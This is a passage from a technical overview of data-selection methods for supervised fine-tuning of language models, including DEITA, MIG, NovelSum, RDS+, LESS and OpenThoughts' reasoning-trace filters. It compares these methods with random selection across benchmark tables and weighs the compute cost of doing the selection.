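| Instruction | c | q | c × q | Similarity to closest chosen example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function that merges two sorted lists, and state its running time | 5 | 5 | 25 | none chosen yet | add |
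| Write Python code to combine two sorted arrays, and say how fast it runs | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 | skip |
| Draft a letter asking a landlord to repair the heating within a week | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.35 | add |
| Explain why the sky is blue | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.30 | add |

Without the similarity check, the second coding example would have taken the place of the question about the sky. But the check blocks only near-duplicates. An example with a similarity of 0.89 passes just as one with 0.10 does, so the final set can still leave out whole topics.

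### DEITA's controlled tests

Liu and colleagues tested each score separately by using it to select 6,000 examples, fine-tuning LLaMA-1 13B on them and evaluating the model on MT-Bench. They used two data pools, a good one of about 300,000 examples from the training sets of strong open models and a poor one of 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly and two other older datasets. Because running ChatGPT on every example was too expensive, they selected from a random 50,000 examples of each pool when testing direct grading.

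| Selection by | Good pool | Poor pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Number of tags (InsTag) | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| DEITA complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Response length | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Direct grading of quality, from 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA quality, from 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Only DEITA's two scores clearly beat random selection on both pools. On the poor pool, picking the longest responses also beat random selection and did almost as well as the trained quality scorer (5.65 against 5.67). Tag counts worked on the good pool but barely beat random selection on the poor one, perhaps because a complex instruction is little use when the response is bad.

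Direct grading, the AlpaGasus method, did worse here than random selection on both pools. Its gap to DEITA in the table is overstated because DEITA had more examples to choose from. When both methods choose from the same 50,000 examples, DEITA's lead shrinks from 0.58 to 0.24 on the good pool and from 1.23 to 0.85 on the poor one. On the good pool, selecting by DEITA's quality score then performs on par with random selection.

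The smaller pool doesn't explain why direct grading did worse than random selection, because a random sample of a random sample is still random. Tied grades may be part of the reason, since ChatGPT gave all four versions of the book answer the same 4.5 when it graded them separately. AlpaGasus avoided this problem by keeping every example that reached its threshold instead of filling a fixed budget. The test may matter too, because Zhao and colleagues also found that selecting highly graded examples did worse than random selection on MT-Bench. But GPT-4 preferred the AlpaGasus model to its random baseline, so the conflicting results remain partly unexplained.

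To test diversity separately, Liu and colleagues restricted each pool to examples whose combined score was close to average. Random selection scored 5.82 on the good pool and 4.34 on the poor one. Requiring each example to add a new tag raised the scores to 6.10 and 4.46, and the similarity check raised them to 6.17 and 4.68.

The full method scored 6.46 with 6,000 examples from the good pool, so quality and diversity together added 0.19 over complexity alone. The InsTag method, using its publicly released tagger, scored 6.09, well below the 6.44 that Lu and colleagues had reported. The gain was much larger with Mistral-7B, which scored 7.22 when trained on 6,000 DEITA examples, compared with 5.89 when trained on 10,000 random ones.

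Four researchers also compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DEITA model to the random baseline in 34% of cases, preferred the baseline in 23% and saw no significant difference in 43%. This is one of the few human comparisons with random selection, but a gap of 11 answers in 100 could easily be due to chance.

On four benchmarks with fixed answers, 10,000 DEITA examples raised LLaMA-1's average from 60.14 with random selection to 64.27. Most of the gain came from MMLU, which rose from 47.35 to 60.60. With LLaMA-2, MMLU barely changed (55.22 to 55.33) and the average rose by only 1.4 points.

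### Does complexity just mean length?

DEITA's complexity score strongly favours long texts, according to *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025). A budget counted in examples does not account for this, because 6,000 long examples contain far more text than 6,000 short ones. Part of DEITA's lead over random selection may therefore come from training on more tokens.

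Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) removed that advantage in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They sorted examples by each of several simple metrics, split them into low, middle and high bands with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each band. The response ratio, which reflects how much of an example is the answer, predicted training value better and more consistently than the common alternatives. This makes sense because SFT usually trains only on the answer.

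### Scoring the set as a whole

DEITA treats diversity as a yes-or-no check at the end. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, put quality and diversity into one quantity. Each example has a DEITA quality-and-complexity score s and a set of topic labels. In simplified form, the value of a set D is

$$E(D) = \sum_{k} \Bigl(\sum_{i \in D_k} s_i\Bigr)^{0.8}$$

where D_k holds the chosen examples with label k. The exponent makes each further example on a topic worth less than the one before. Suppose the set already has one mathematics example with a score of 10, worth 10^0.8 = 6.3. A second one raises the total for mathematics to 20^0.8 = 11.0, a gain of 4.7. A history example with a score of only 8 would add 8^0.8 = 5.3, so MIG picks history. The full method also passes part of each example's score on to related labels, so that a geometry example counts somewhat towards algebra. It then repeatedly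 adds the example with the largest estimated gain.

Chen and colleagues selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples used to train the open Tülu 3 models with SFT. The scores below give equal weight to the average of six benchmarks with fixed answers and the average of three tests with LLM judges.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 53.59 | not reported | 57.74 |
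| Random | 51.81 | 48.51 | 57.32 |
| InsTag | 51.17 | 49.88 | 58.48 |
| DEITA | 52.83 | 47.69 | 58.11 |
| MIG | 55.32 | 51.73 | 59.81 |

MIG beat random selection by 2.5 to 3.5 points, while InsTag and DEITA each scored below random selection with one student model. DEITA's low Mistral result is due entirely to HumanEval, where the model solved 11.59% of problems, compared with 42.07% for the random baseline. This gap is probably due more to badly formatted code than to lost ability.

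With Llama, MIG's lead over the full pool comes only from the LLM-judged tests. On the fixed-answer benchmarks, MIG averaged 67.64 and the full pool averaged 68.79. Chen and colleagues used a single random draw, and they tuned MIG's settings on this pool with the same benchmarks. One of these settings is the sharing between related labels, and removing it lowers the Llama score by 2.76 points, to about DEITA's level. The leads with Mistral and Qwen are more convincing because the settings were not tuned on those models.

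Chen and colleagues also retested DEITA on its own high-quality pool, using the 6,000 examples that Liu and colleagues released and a newer student model, Llama-3.1-8B. DEITA scored 40.15 overall and random selection 39.81. DEITA was ahead on the LLM-judged tests (31.60 to 29.94) but behind on the benchmarks with fixed answers (48.70 to 49.69). Chen and colleagues suggest that DEITA scores and tag counts favour conversations with many turns, while mathematics and coding examples usually have only one.

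### Which measure of diversity predicts results?

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each and trained a separate LLaMA-3-8B model on each. They then checked how well 11 existing diversity measures predicted the models' scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Measures of vocabulary variety had slightly negative correlations with the scores, while measures based on distances between examples, or on coverage of the data pool, had correlations between 0.68 and 0.86.

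Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up the novelty of every example in the set:

$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(j)} \cdot \sqrt{\rho(x_j)} \cdot d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here d is the distance between two examples' embeddings. The nearest neighbour has rank 1 and the next has rank 2, so close neighbours count most, and a near-duplicate loses much of its novelty. The density ρ is high where the pool is crowded, and it makes small distances there count for more, because two coding problems can have very similar embeddings and still teach different things.

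NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.97, and 0.90 when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 training sets. The first figure is probably too high, partly because the chosen settings were the best of those tried on the same data. Changing the weight on density or on close neighbours lowered the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.91. Some of the sets also consisted mostly of duplicates, or came only from Alpaca or Dolly, whose responses are weaker as well as less varied. It is easier to distinguish such sets from good ones than to rank several good ones.

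Using NovelSum to choose examples is a harder test. Over three runs, models trained on its selections scored 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.07% on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.47% for random selection. Selecting with DEITA's similarity check alone gave 6.17 and 72.57%, no better than random, although the same check had beaten random selection in earlier tests by Liu and colleagues.

*MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tags each instruction with the groups of neurons that respond strongly when a language model reads it, rather than describing the text with embeddings or written tags. It selects instructions that together cover as many of these groups as possible, preferring those that activate more of them. When MADS used a 3-billion-parameter model to choose 15% of a 52,000-example Alpaca dataset, four larger models trained on that subset performed an average of 2.5% better than when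 trained on the full dataset.

### Separate scores for separate tasks

A single quality score is a poor fit for a pool that mixes proofs, programs and poems. Mirza and colleagues sort examples into seven task types, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and judge quality differently for several of them:

- For mathematics, a model scores each step of the solution, and the lowest score counts, since one wrong step spoils the rest.
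- For coding, a model checks the program and writes an improved version. The less it has to change, the higher the score, and an incorrect program gets half.
- For writing and brainstorming, the score depends on how many of the user's stated requirements the response meets.

A model trained on the results of 18 language models scores each example's difficulty by predicting how likely an average model is to fail on it. As in DEITA, the method multiplies difficulty by quality. It then fills a fixed quota for each task type, mostly by taking the best example from each of many clusters.

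Selecting 100,000 of 707,000 examples this way gave the highest average score across five base models and 13 benchmarks, ahead of random selection, selecting the longest responses, DEITA and using the full pool. On MT-Bench, which was tested only with Mistral-7B, it matched random selection.

The quotas did not beat random selection on an unbalanced pool. Mirza and colleagues built a pool in which two task types made up about 96% of the examples, and selected 25,000 examples from it. The quotas corrected the imbalance, while DEITA made it worse and also failed to beat random selection. The researchers tested only one kind of imbalance and warn against reading too much into the result. The quotas may not have helped because filling them for rare task types means accepting weaker examples.

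### Learning the weights

Multiplying two scores is an arbitrary way to combine them. In *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compute a weighted sum of eight indicators, including AlpaGasus grades, DEITA scores, IFD, length and perplexity, and search for the best weights for each model and task. Fine-tuning a model to test each candidate set of weights would take about 220 hours, so they put some of the selected examples into the prompt as demonstrations and measure how well the model answers a small set of test questions. Two hundred of these trials take about 10 hours.

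They used this method to select 30% of GSM8K's training problems for models that had already been trained to follow instructions:

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.67 | 79.08 | 72.10 |
| Full training set | 58.61 | 75.36 | 64.67 |
| Random 30% | 50.80 | 75.28 | 61.49 |
| DEITA 30% | 52.01 | 76.27 | 62.70 |
| Learned weights 30% | 55.42 | 79.00 | 65.96 |
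| Learned weights plus DEITA's similarity check | 51.25 | 78.62 | 64.06 |

Learned weights beat random selection by about four points for each model. For Qwen and Llama, though, every training set lowered the score, so even the best selection was worse than no further training.

The weights differ widely between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight for AlpaGasus grades was 0.05 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama, and the weight for DEITA complexity was 0.03 for Llama and 0.68 for Mistral. Song and colleagues conclude that good data is different for each model. But several indicators overlap, so different weights can select similar examples. Using one set of weights for all three models lowered scores by only 0.5 to 1.9 points, which suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on the model.

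Adding the similarity check lowered all three scores, by as much as 4.2 points for Mistral. Song and colleagues think the check removed problems that look alike but need different reasoning. The density term in NovelSum is meant to handle this situation.

### Quality without diversity

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of three signals on data for models that take images as well as text. The first signal is preference. After the student trains for one step on a batch, the examples whose loss fell most count as preferred, and a small model learns to predict this for the rest of the pool. The second is a quality grade from 1 to 5 given by another model, and the third is distance from the examples already chosen. The method rescales the signals, adds them up and picks the example with the highest total at each step.

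Sun and colleagues selected 10% of Vision-Flan, a set of about 186,000 examples covering 187 visual tasks, to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. A score of 100 means the model performs as well on average as one trained on all the data.

| Signals used | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 95.30 |
| Preference | 92.33 |
| Preference and quality | 93.25 |
| Preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
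| All three | 102.63 |

Both selections that ignored diversity did worse than random selection, and all three that included it did better. Sun and colleagues explain that the examples a model learns fastest tend to be easy and similar, and grading them for quality doesn't make the selection more varied. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, since random selection's own score rose and then fell as the budget grew, from 92.96 at 5% to 95.30 at 10% and 93.82 at 15%.

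The experiment did not include selection by quality alone or by diversity alone, so the table doesn't show how much the grades add to diversity. SemDeDup, an older method that only removes near-duplicates, scored 98.97 in the same experiment, so it achieved most of the gain over random selection without grading any examples.

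## Does careful selection beat random selection?

The favourable results described so far come mostly from small pools, but developers of widely used models often choose from millions of examples from many sources. When other researchers repeated the tests on pools like these, most methods did no better than random selection, and some did clearly worse. The main exception ranks examples by how closely they resemble the tasks the model will be used for, so it works best when developers know those tasks in advance.

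### Six methods against five random draws

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tests six methods on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat has about 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples from each pool, then fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection.

The methods include LESS, IFD and selection by highest loss. SelectIT has the model rate each example from 1 to 5, using several wordings of the prompt, and favours examples whose ratings are high, confident and consistent. DiverseEvol trains the student in rounds, each time adding the examples farthest from those already chosen. ZIP selects examples that compress poorly as a group, a sign that they repeat little. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and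 instruction following.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, worst to best of five draws | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Highest loss | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
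| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Token length | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

Of the six methods' 24 results, five were above the best random draw, nine were within the random range and ten were below the worst draw. No method beat random selection consistently, and none came close to statistical significance (the lowest p-value was 0.30). The spread of the random draws is better evidence than the significance test, which seems to pool scores from different benchmarks. Those scores run from about 30 to over 80, so the test could easily miss a real gain of one or two points.

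The result for LESS is weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use. LESS needs a target set, and because the researchers wanted a general model, they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool. LESS then searches for examples typical of the pool, which random selection already provides.

Token length was the only criterion that clearly helped one of the students. The researchers divided each pool into clusters of similar examples and selected examples by length from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size. With Llama3, this beat the best random draw by 2.2 points on OpenHermes and 1.2 on WildChat, but with Qwen2 its score fell within the range of the random draws. The researchers suggest that weaker pretrained models gain most from long texts. As with DEITA, part of the gain may come from training on more tokens.

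They then tried the same clustering with LESS, IFD, SelectIT and highest loss on OpenHermes, taking the best-scoring examples from each cluster. This raised the average for highest loss by 3.2 points with Qwen2 and 4.9 with Llama3. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. But even with clustering, all four methods averaged below the mean of the random draws with both students.

### RDS+: similarity to the target tasks

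Ivison and colleagues tested the same methods with more examples to choose from. Their larger pool held 5.8 million examples, all the data the developers of the open Tülu 2 models considered before cutting it down. The smaller pool was a random 200,000 of these. They selected 10,000 examples from each pool to train Llama-2-7B. For methods that use a target set, they made a separate selection for each of seven benchmarks. The figures for random selection are means of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

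| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| Embedding model NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embedding model GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool contains everything the smaller one does, so a good method should improve with it. IFD and both perplexity methods got worse. RDS+, a form of representation-based data similarity, improved by 4.1 points.

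RDS+ turns each example into a vector by running a language model over the instruction and response and averaging the hidden states of the last layer. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at each token. In these models the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later states take in more of the text. RDS+ therefore gives them more weight. With h_i for the state at token i of an example with L tokens, the vector is

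$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \cdots + L}$$

In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between every candidate and every example in the target set, and selects the closest candidates for each target example in round-robin order. The weighting accounts for little of the gain. A plain average of the hidden states scored 45.8 on the smaller pool, against 46.4 with the weights.

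Most of RDS+'s lead over balanced random selection on the larger pool comes from two benchmarks. RDS+ scored 33.9 on GSM8K and 53.5 on AlpacaEval, while balanced random selection scored 16.5 and 29.0. On MMLU and BBH, the gap was less than three points.

Deployed models need one training set for many tasks. To build one, Ivison and colleagues scored each candidate by its closest match in each task's target set, then selected the top-scoring candidates for each task in turn. Averaging the similarities over tasks instead lowered the result from 50.9 to 47.9, because similarities are generally higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, so mathematics examples displaced chat examples.

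Llama-2-7B averaged 50.8 when trained on 326,000 examples that RDS+ selected in turns, and 50.9 when trained on the full pool of 5.8 million. Training on 326,000 examples from balanced random selection gave 47.5, and the mixture that the Tülu 2 developers put together by hand gave 49.5. With more than a million selected examples, RDS+ did better than the full pool.

This comparison somewhat favors careful selection, however, because its target sets came from the same benchmarks that measured the result, and random selection doesn't use them. Ivison and colleagues checked this by using Arena-Hard's general chat requests as the target set instead. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average hardly changed (50.4). They then repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 939,000 examples from the 4.8 million considered for Tülu 3. In that experiment, the Arena-Hard selection averaged 67.3, far below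 balanced random selection at 74.7. RDS+ with the benchmarks' own target sets averaged 76.1, but its lead over balanced random selection is only about half a point when AlpacaEval is excluded.

The choice of pool matters for other targeted methods too. Nayak and colleagues found that embeddings could match LESS when selecting from Dolci Instruct, the more recent Olmo 3 data. With the Tülu 2 pool, fine-tuning on any of the selections lowered Qwen3 4B's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

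### Coverage against difficulty

Random selection may do well because it preserves the variety of the pool, while difficulty scores pick examples that resemble one another. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested this explanation in *Rethinking Data Selection*, using three datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They selected examples with five difficulty scores, including perplexity, the student's confidence in the right answer over the course of training, and how much the gradients varied. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of each dataset. The best difficulty score depended on the dataset, while random selection was consistently competitive and often gave the highest accuracy.

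To measure coverage, they grouped each dataset into clusters and compared how the full data and the selected data were spread over them. Let P_j be the share of the full data in cluster j, Q_j the share of the selected data, and M_j the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

Lower divergence means better coverage. If the data is split evenly between two clusters, a selection with the same split has a divergence of 0, a selection split 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.10, and a selection from a single cluster has a divergence of 0.22.

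Random selection had the lowest average divergence on every dataset, with both models and at every budget. The correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. Selection size probably explains part of this correlation, because the calculation includes selections from 1% to 75%, and larger selections both resemble the full data more and train better models. Pandia and colleagues also note that they have not shown that coverage causes higher accuracy.

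As a more direct test, they selected for coverage alone, forming as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one at random from each. On the question-answering datasets, this performed about as well as random selection, which the explanation predicts if a random draw already covers a narrow dataset. Choosing the highest-perplexity example from each cluster brought no improvement and lowered accuracy at small budgets.

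Narrow multiple-choice datasets don't represent assistant training well, so Pandia and colleagues also ran the comparison on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture. They tested OLMo 2 7B on MMLU, BBH and HumanEval with five different amounts of selected data. Selecting for coverage beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. With 5% of the data, coverage selection scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for all 50,000 examples. But with the same 5% share, random selection scored higher on HumanEval, 36.5 to 31.8. The gains are small, but unlike RDS+, this method needs no target set.

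Selecting difficult examples did the most harm when the selection was very small. A model trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for one trained on 500 random examples. With 2,500 high-perplexity examples, the scores rose to 47.2 and 30.3. The 500 hardest examples may have lacked something basic, such as the usual form of an answer.

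### Why the gains shrink in large mixed pools

A filter helps most when a pool contains many bad examples, as Alpaca does. In the DEITA experiments, selecting by quality score beat random selection by about twice as much on the poor pool as on the good one.

The meaning of a score also changes when a pool has many sources. One model wrote every response in Alpaca in much the same style, so scores there compare similar responses, but in a mixed pool a score may mainly reflect which source an example came from. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD strongly favoured ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and that perplexity favoured FLAN, a collection of older language tasks. When they used IFD to select 326,000 examples, they in effect selected a chat dataset. The model trained on it scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval and 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 43.2 and 87.9 for balanced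 random selection.

With a fixed budget, a larger pool also makes selection more extreme. Choosing 10,000 examples takes the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. If a score is only loosely related to an example's value, a stricter cutoff keeps a larger share of examples that the score overrates, much as strong optimisation against a reward model exploits the model's errors. This would explain why selection by IFD and perplexity got worse as the pool grew, while random selection hardly changed.

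The budget matters as well, because a larger random sample looks more like the whole pool. Nayak and colleagues derive a limit on how much the selection closest to a target set can improve on a random one. In simplified form, for a budget of B examples, the reduction in test loss is at most

$$C\bigl(a\,B^{-1/d} + b\,B^{-1/2} + W_{\text{pool}} + W_{\text{closest}}\bigr)$$

Here d is the dimension of the vectors that represent the examples, and C, a and b don't depend on B. W_pool is the distance between the pool and the target set, and W_closest is the distance that remains for the best selection. The first two terms shrink as the budget grows, but W_pool doesn't, so targeted selection can keep its advantage when the pool is very different from the target tasks. The proof assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, so the formula is only a guide.

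The Tülu 2 pool fits this account. About 71% of it comes from Open Orca and another 23% from FLAN, so a plain random draw contains little else. With 326,000 examples, sampling equally from every source raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.5 for almost no compute. RDS+ then added another 3.3 points. Random selection therefore gives good coverage only if the pool is reasonably balanced.

### Counting the cost of selection

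Training on fewer examples saves compute, but scoring the pool also takes compute. For a model with N weights, reading one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and training on it or computing its gradient takes about 6N. Ivison and colleagues estimate that LESS computes gradients for the whole pool three times. If the same model is used for selection and training, this takes 1.5 times as much compute as training on the entire pool for two epochs.

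RDS+ only needs to read the pool. Ivison and colleagues assume T = 2,048 tokens per example and two epochs of training. For a pool of P examples and D selected ones, their estimates are

$$C_{\text{random}} = 12NTD, \qquad C_{\text{RDS+}} = 12NTD + 4NTP$$

The extra term equals the compute needed to train on P/3 more examples. With the pool of 5.8 million, selecting and training on 10,000 examples with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on about 1.9 million random ones. At a budget of 326,000 examples, the equivalent is about 2.3 million random ones. Ivison and colleagues found that from roughly this budget upward, RDS+ gives better results than random selection for the same total compute.

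Using smaller models to select data can reduce the compute required. Eight student models of up to 70 billion parameters averaged 61.9 when trained on data selected by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 63.0 for data selected by Llama 2 7B and 62.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Nayak and colleagues found that even models with 135 million parameters could use LESS to select useful data for Llama-2-7B.

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) trained more than 600 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute. LESS gave the best results when they counted only the compute used for training. When they also counted selection, matching words or small embeddings worked better for students with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS became worthwhile only with a 70-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter selector. They estimate from fitted curves that the student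 should be about 5 times as large as the selector for perplexity and 10 times for gradients. Reusing the gradients for several target tasks reduces the compute per task, but LESS needed 20 tasks to become the better choice. Ivison and colleagues point out that this study used a fairly small pool and a single epoch of training. With more epochs, selection takes up a smaller share of the total compute.

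LLM grading has a price too. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, list what it would cost to select from four pools and to train LLaMA-7B on everything:

| Pool | Examples | Grading with GPT-3.5 (AlpaGasus) | DEITA | IFD | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN | 88,000 | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
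| Evol-Instruct | 196,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

Grading always cost less than full training, though on the first three pools it cost at least 70% as much. IFD always cost more than full training, and DEITA did on three of the four pools. These sums are small, and a developer who wants the best model rather than the cheapest one may be willing to pay them. But saving compute is not a reason to use IFD on pools of this size.

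### Do graders and reward models do better?

The two large-scale comparisons leave out some of the most widely used methods. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* excludes grading by stronger external models because of its cost, although it includes SelectIT, a similar method in which the model being trained grades the data. Ivison and colleagues tested no LLM grader or reward model. RDS+ measures relevance to known tasks, so its success doesn't show whether judging quality would help.

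Diddee and Ippolito do include graders. They compared AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and selecting the longest responses with three random draws, using up to 10,000 examples from the four pools above. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on length-corrected AlpacaEval. Rankings changed with the number of examples selected. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Rankings also changed with the test. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a wider set of benchmarks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat every selection method.

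DEITA, whose scorers learned from ChatGPT's grades, has had mixed results in later tests. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) uses a pool of 50,000 examples from 13 sources and measures how much training lowers the loss on held-out data. With Qwen3-8B, DEITA lowered the loss by 0.531 in one comparison and 0.579 in another, against 0.549 and 0.567 for random selection. With Llama-3.2-3B, random selection lowered the loss by 0.076, while DEITA raised it by 0.109. In the MIG comparison described earlier, DEITA beat random selection with two of three students, and MIG, which also rewards diversity, beat it with all three. On mixed pools, selecting by grades seems more reliable when the method also keeps the selection varied.

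No single selection score has been dependable across tasks. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best one varies with the task and model size. For all three models tested, training on random subsets gave average reasoning scores within a point of training on the full data. The paper's proposed method, which searches for a combination of selection steps, gave the highest average for each model.

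There is less evidence on selecting data with reward models. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which trains a model to evaluate other models' answers, compared subsets chosen by a reward model with random subsets of the same size. Filtering greatly improved some datasets and had less effect on others, so the team decided for each dataset whether to filter it. An assistant may need different data from an evaluator like this one.

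*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward models choose across prompts. Each model selected the highest-scoring fixed share of a pool of responses, and separate ratings measured the quality of the selected set. The reward model that was most accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt selected a lower-rated set than one trained so that its average score for each prompt matched the average rating. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from other responses, preserved the ranking within each prompt but lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six open reward models and both closed judges tested. So the differences in average score between prompts, which pairwise training does not constrain, carried useful information in these models. The test did not train a student on the selected responses, and a highly rated set may still lack the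 coverage that makes random selection hard to beat.

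## Which filters help when the responses are long chains of reasoning?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers teach this with SFT on reasoning traces written by another model, the teacher, which can run to more than 10,000 tokens. A program can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but checking each of several hundred steps is much harder, so the obvious filter is to keep only traces with correct final answers. In the largest controlled study so far, this filter made little difference, while the choice of problems and teacher mattered a lot.

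### OpenThoughts: testing each step of a pipeline

That study, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), first appeared as *OpenThoughts* (2025) and covers more than 1,000 experiments. For each option they tested, the researchers built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding and science. They adopted the best option at each step before moving to the next. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher until the last step. The reported standard errors are mostly about half a point, but they reflect repeated testing of one trained model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

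They first compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions. The same teacher answered every question, yet the students' average scores ranged from 21.6 to 38.8 across the coding sources and from 24.4 to 38.1 across the mathematics ones. Some sources were so small that their questions had to be repeated, which may exaggerate the gap. The best sources included both human-written and model-written questions.

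Mixing many sources lowered students' average score, from 41.3 with questions from the two best coding sources to 36.4 with questions from the best 16. Each added source ranked below the ones before it, so the result shows that extra variety didn't make up for weaker questions, not that diversity is useless.

The researchers then filtered the questions within the chosen sources. One filter had GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. Another had an ordinary model answer each question briefly and kept the questions with the longest answers, on the theory that harder questions need more words. The columns show which kind of question the students trained on, and the scores are averages over all eight benchmarks.

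| Questions kept | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| Rated hardest | 43.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-nano | 42.2 | 39.4 | 35.6 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 41.9 | 35.9 |

The best filter beat random selection by 3.3 points for coding questions, 6.7 for mathematics and 2.1 for science. These gains are larger than most filters have achieved on ordinary assistant data. Difficulty ratings helped only with coding questions, and even there the student's gain came from the mathematics and science benchmarks. It did slightly worse on the coding benchmarks than with random questions (27.7 against 28.6). The length filter's results also depend on which model writes the answers. When GPT-4o-mini answered the mathematics questions, the student's average fell to 6.8, which is low enough to suggest that something was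 wrong with the data.

### More answers, or only the right ones?

A developer can also enlarge a dataset by asking the teacher to answer each question several times. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues tested this with the total fixed at 31,600 examples, so 16 answers per question left only about 2,000 questions. For coding and science, this worked about as well as one answer each to 31,600 questions, or slightly better. For mathematics, with exact duplicates removed, one answer per question scored highest in the paper's detailed tables (41.7, against 40.1 for 16 answers). They still chose 16 for every subject because it lets them expand a good source sixteenfold.

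To test answer filters, they generated 63,200 answers and, for each filter, trained a student model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They also trained a student on all 63,200.

| Answers kept | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random 31,600 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by a GPT model | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| In agreement with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
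| Longest | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Shortest | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |

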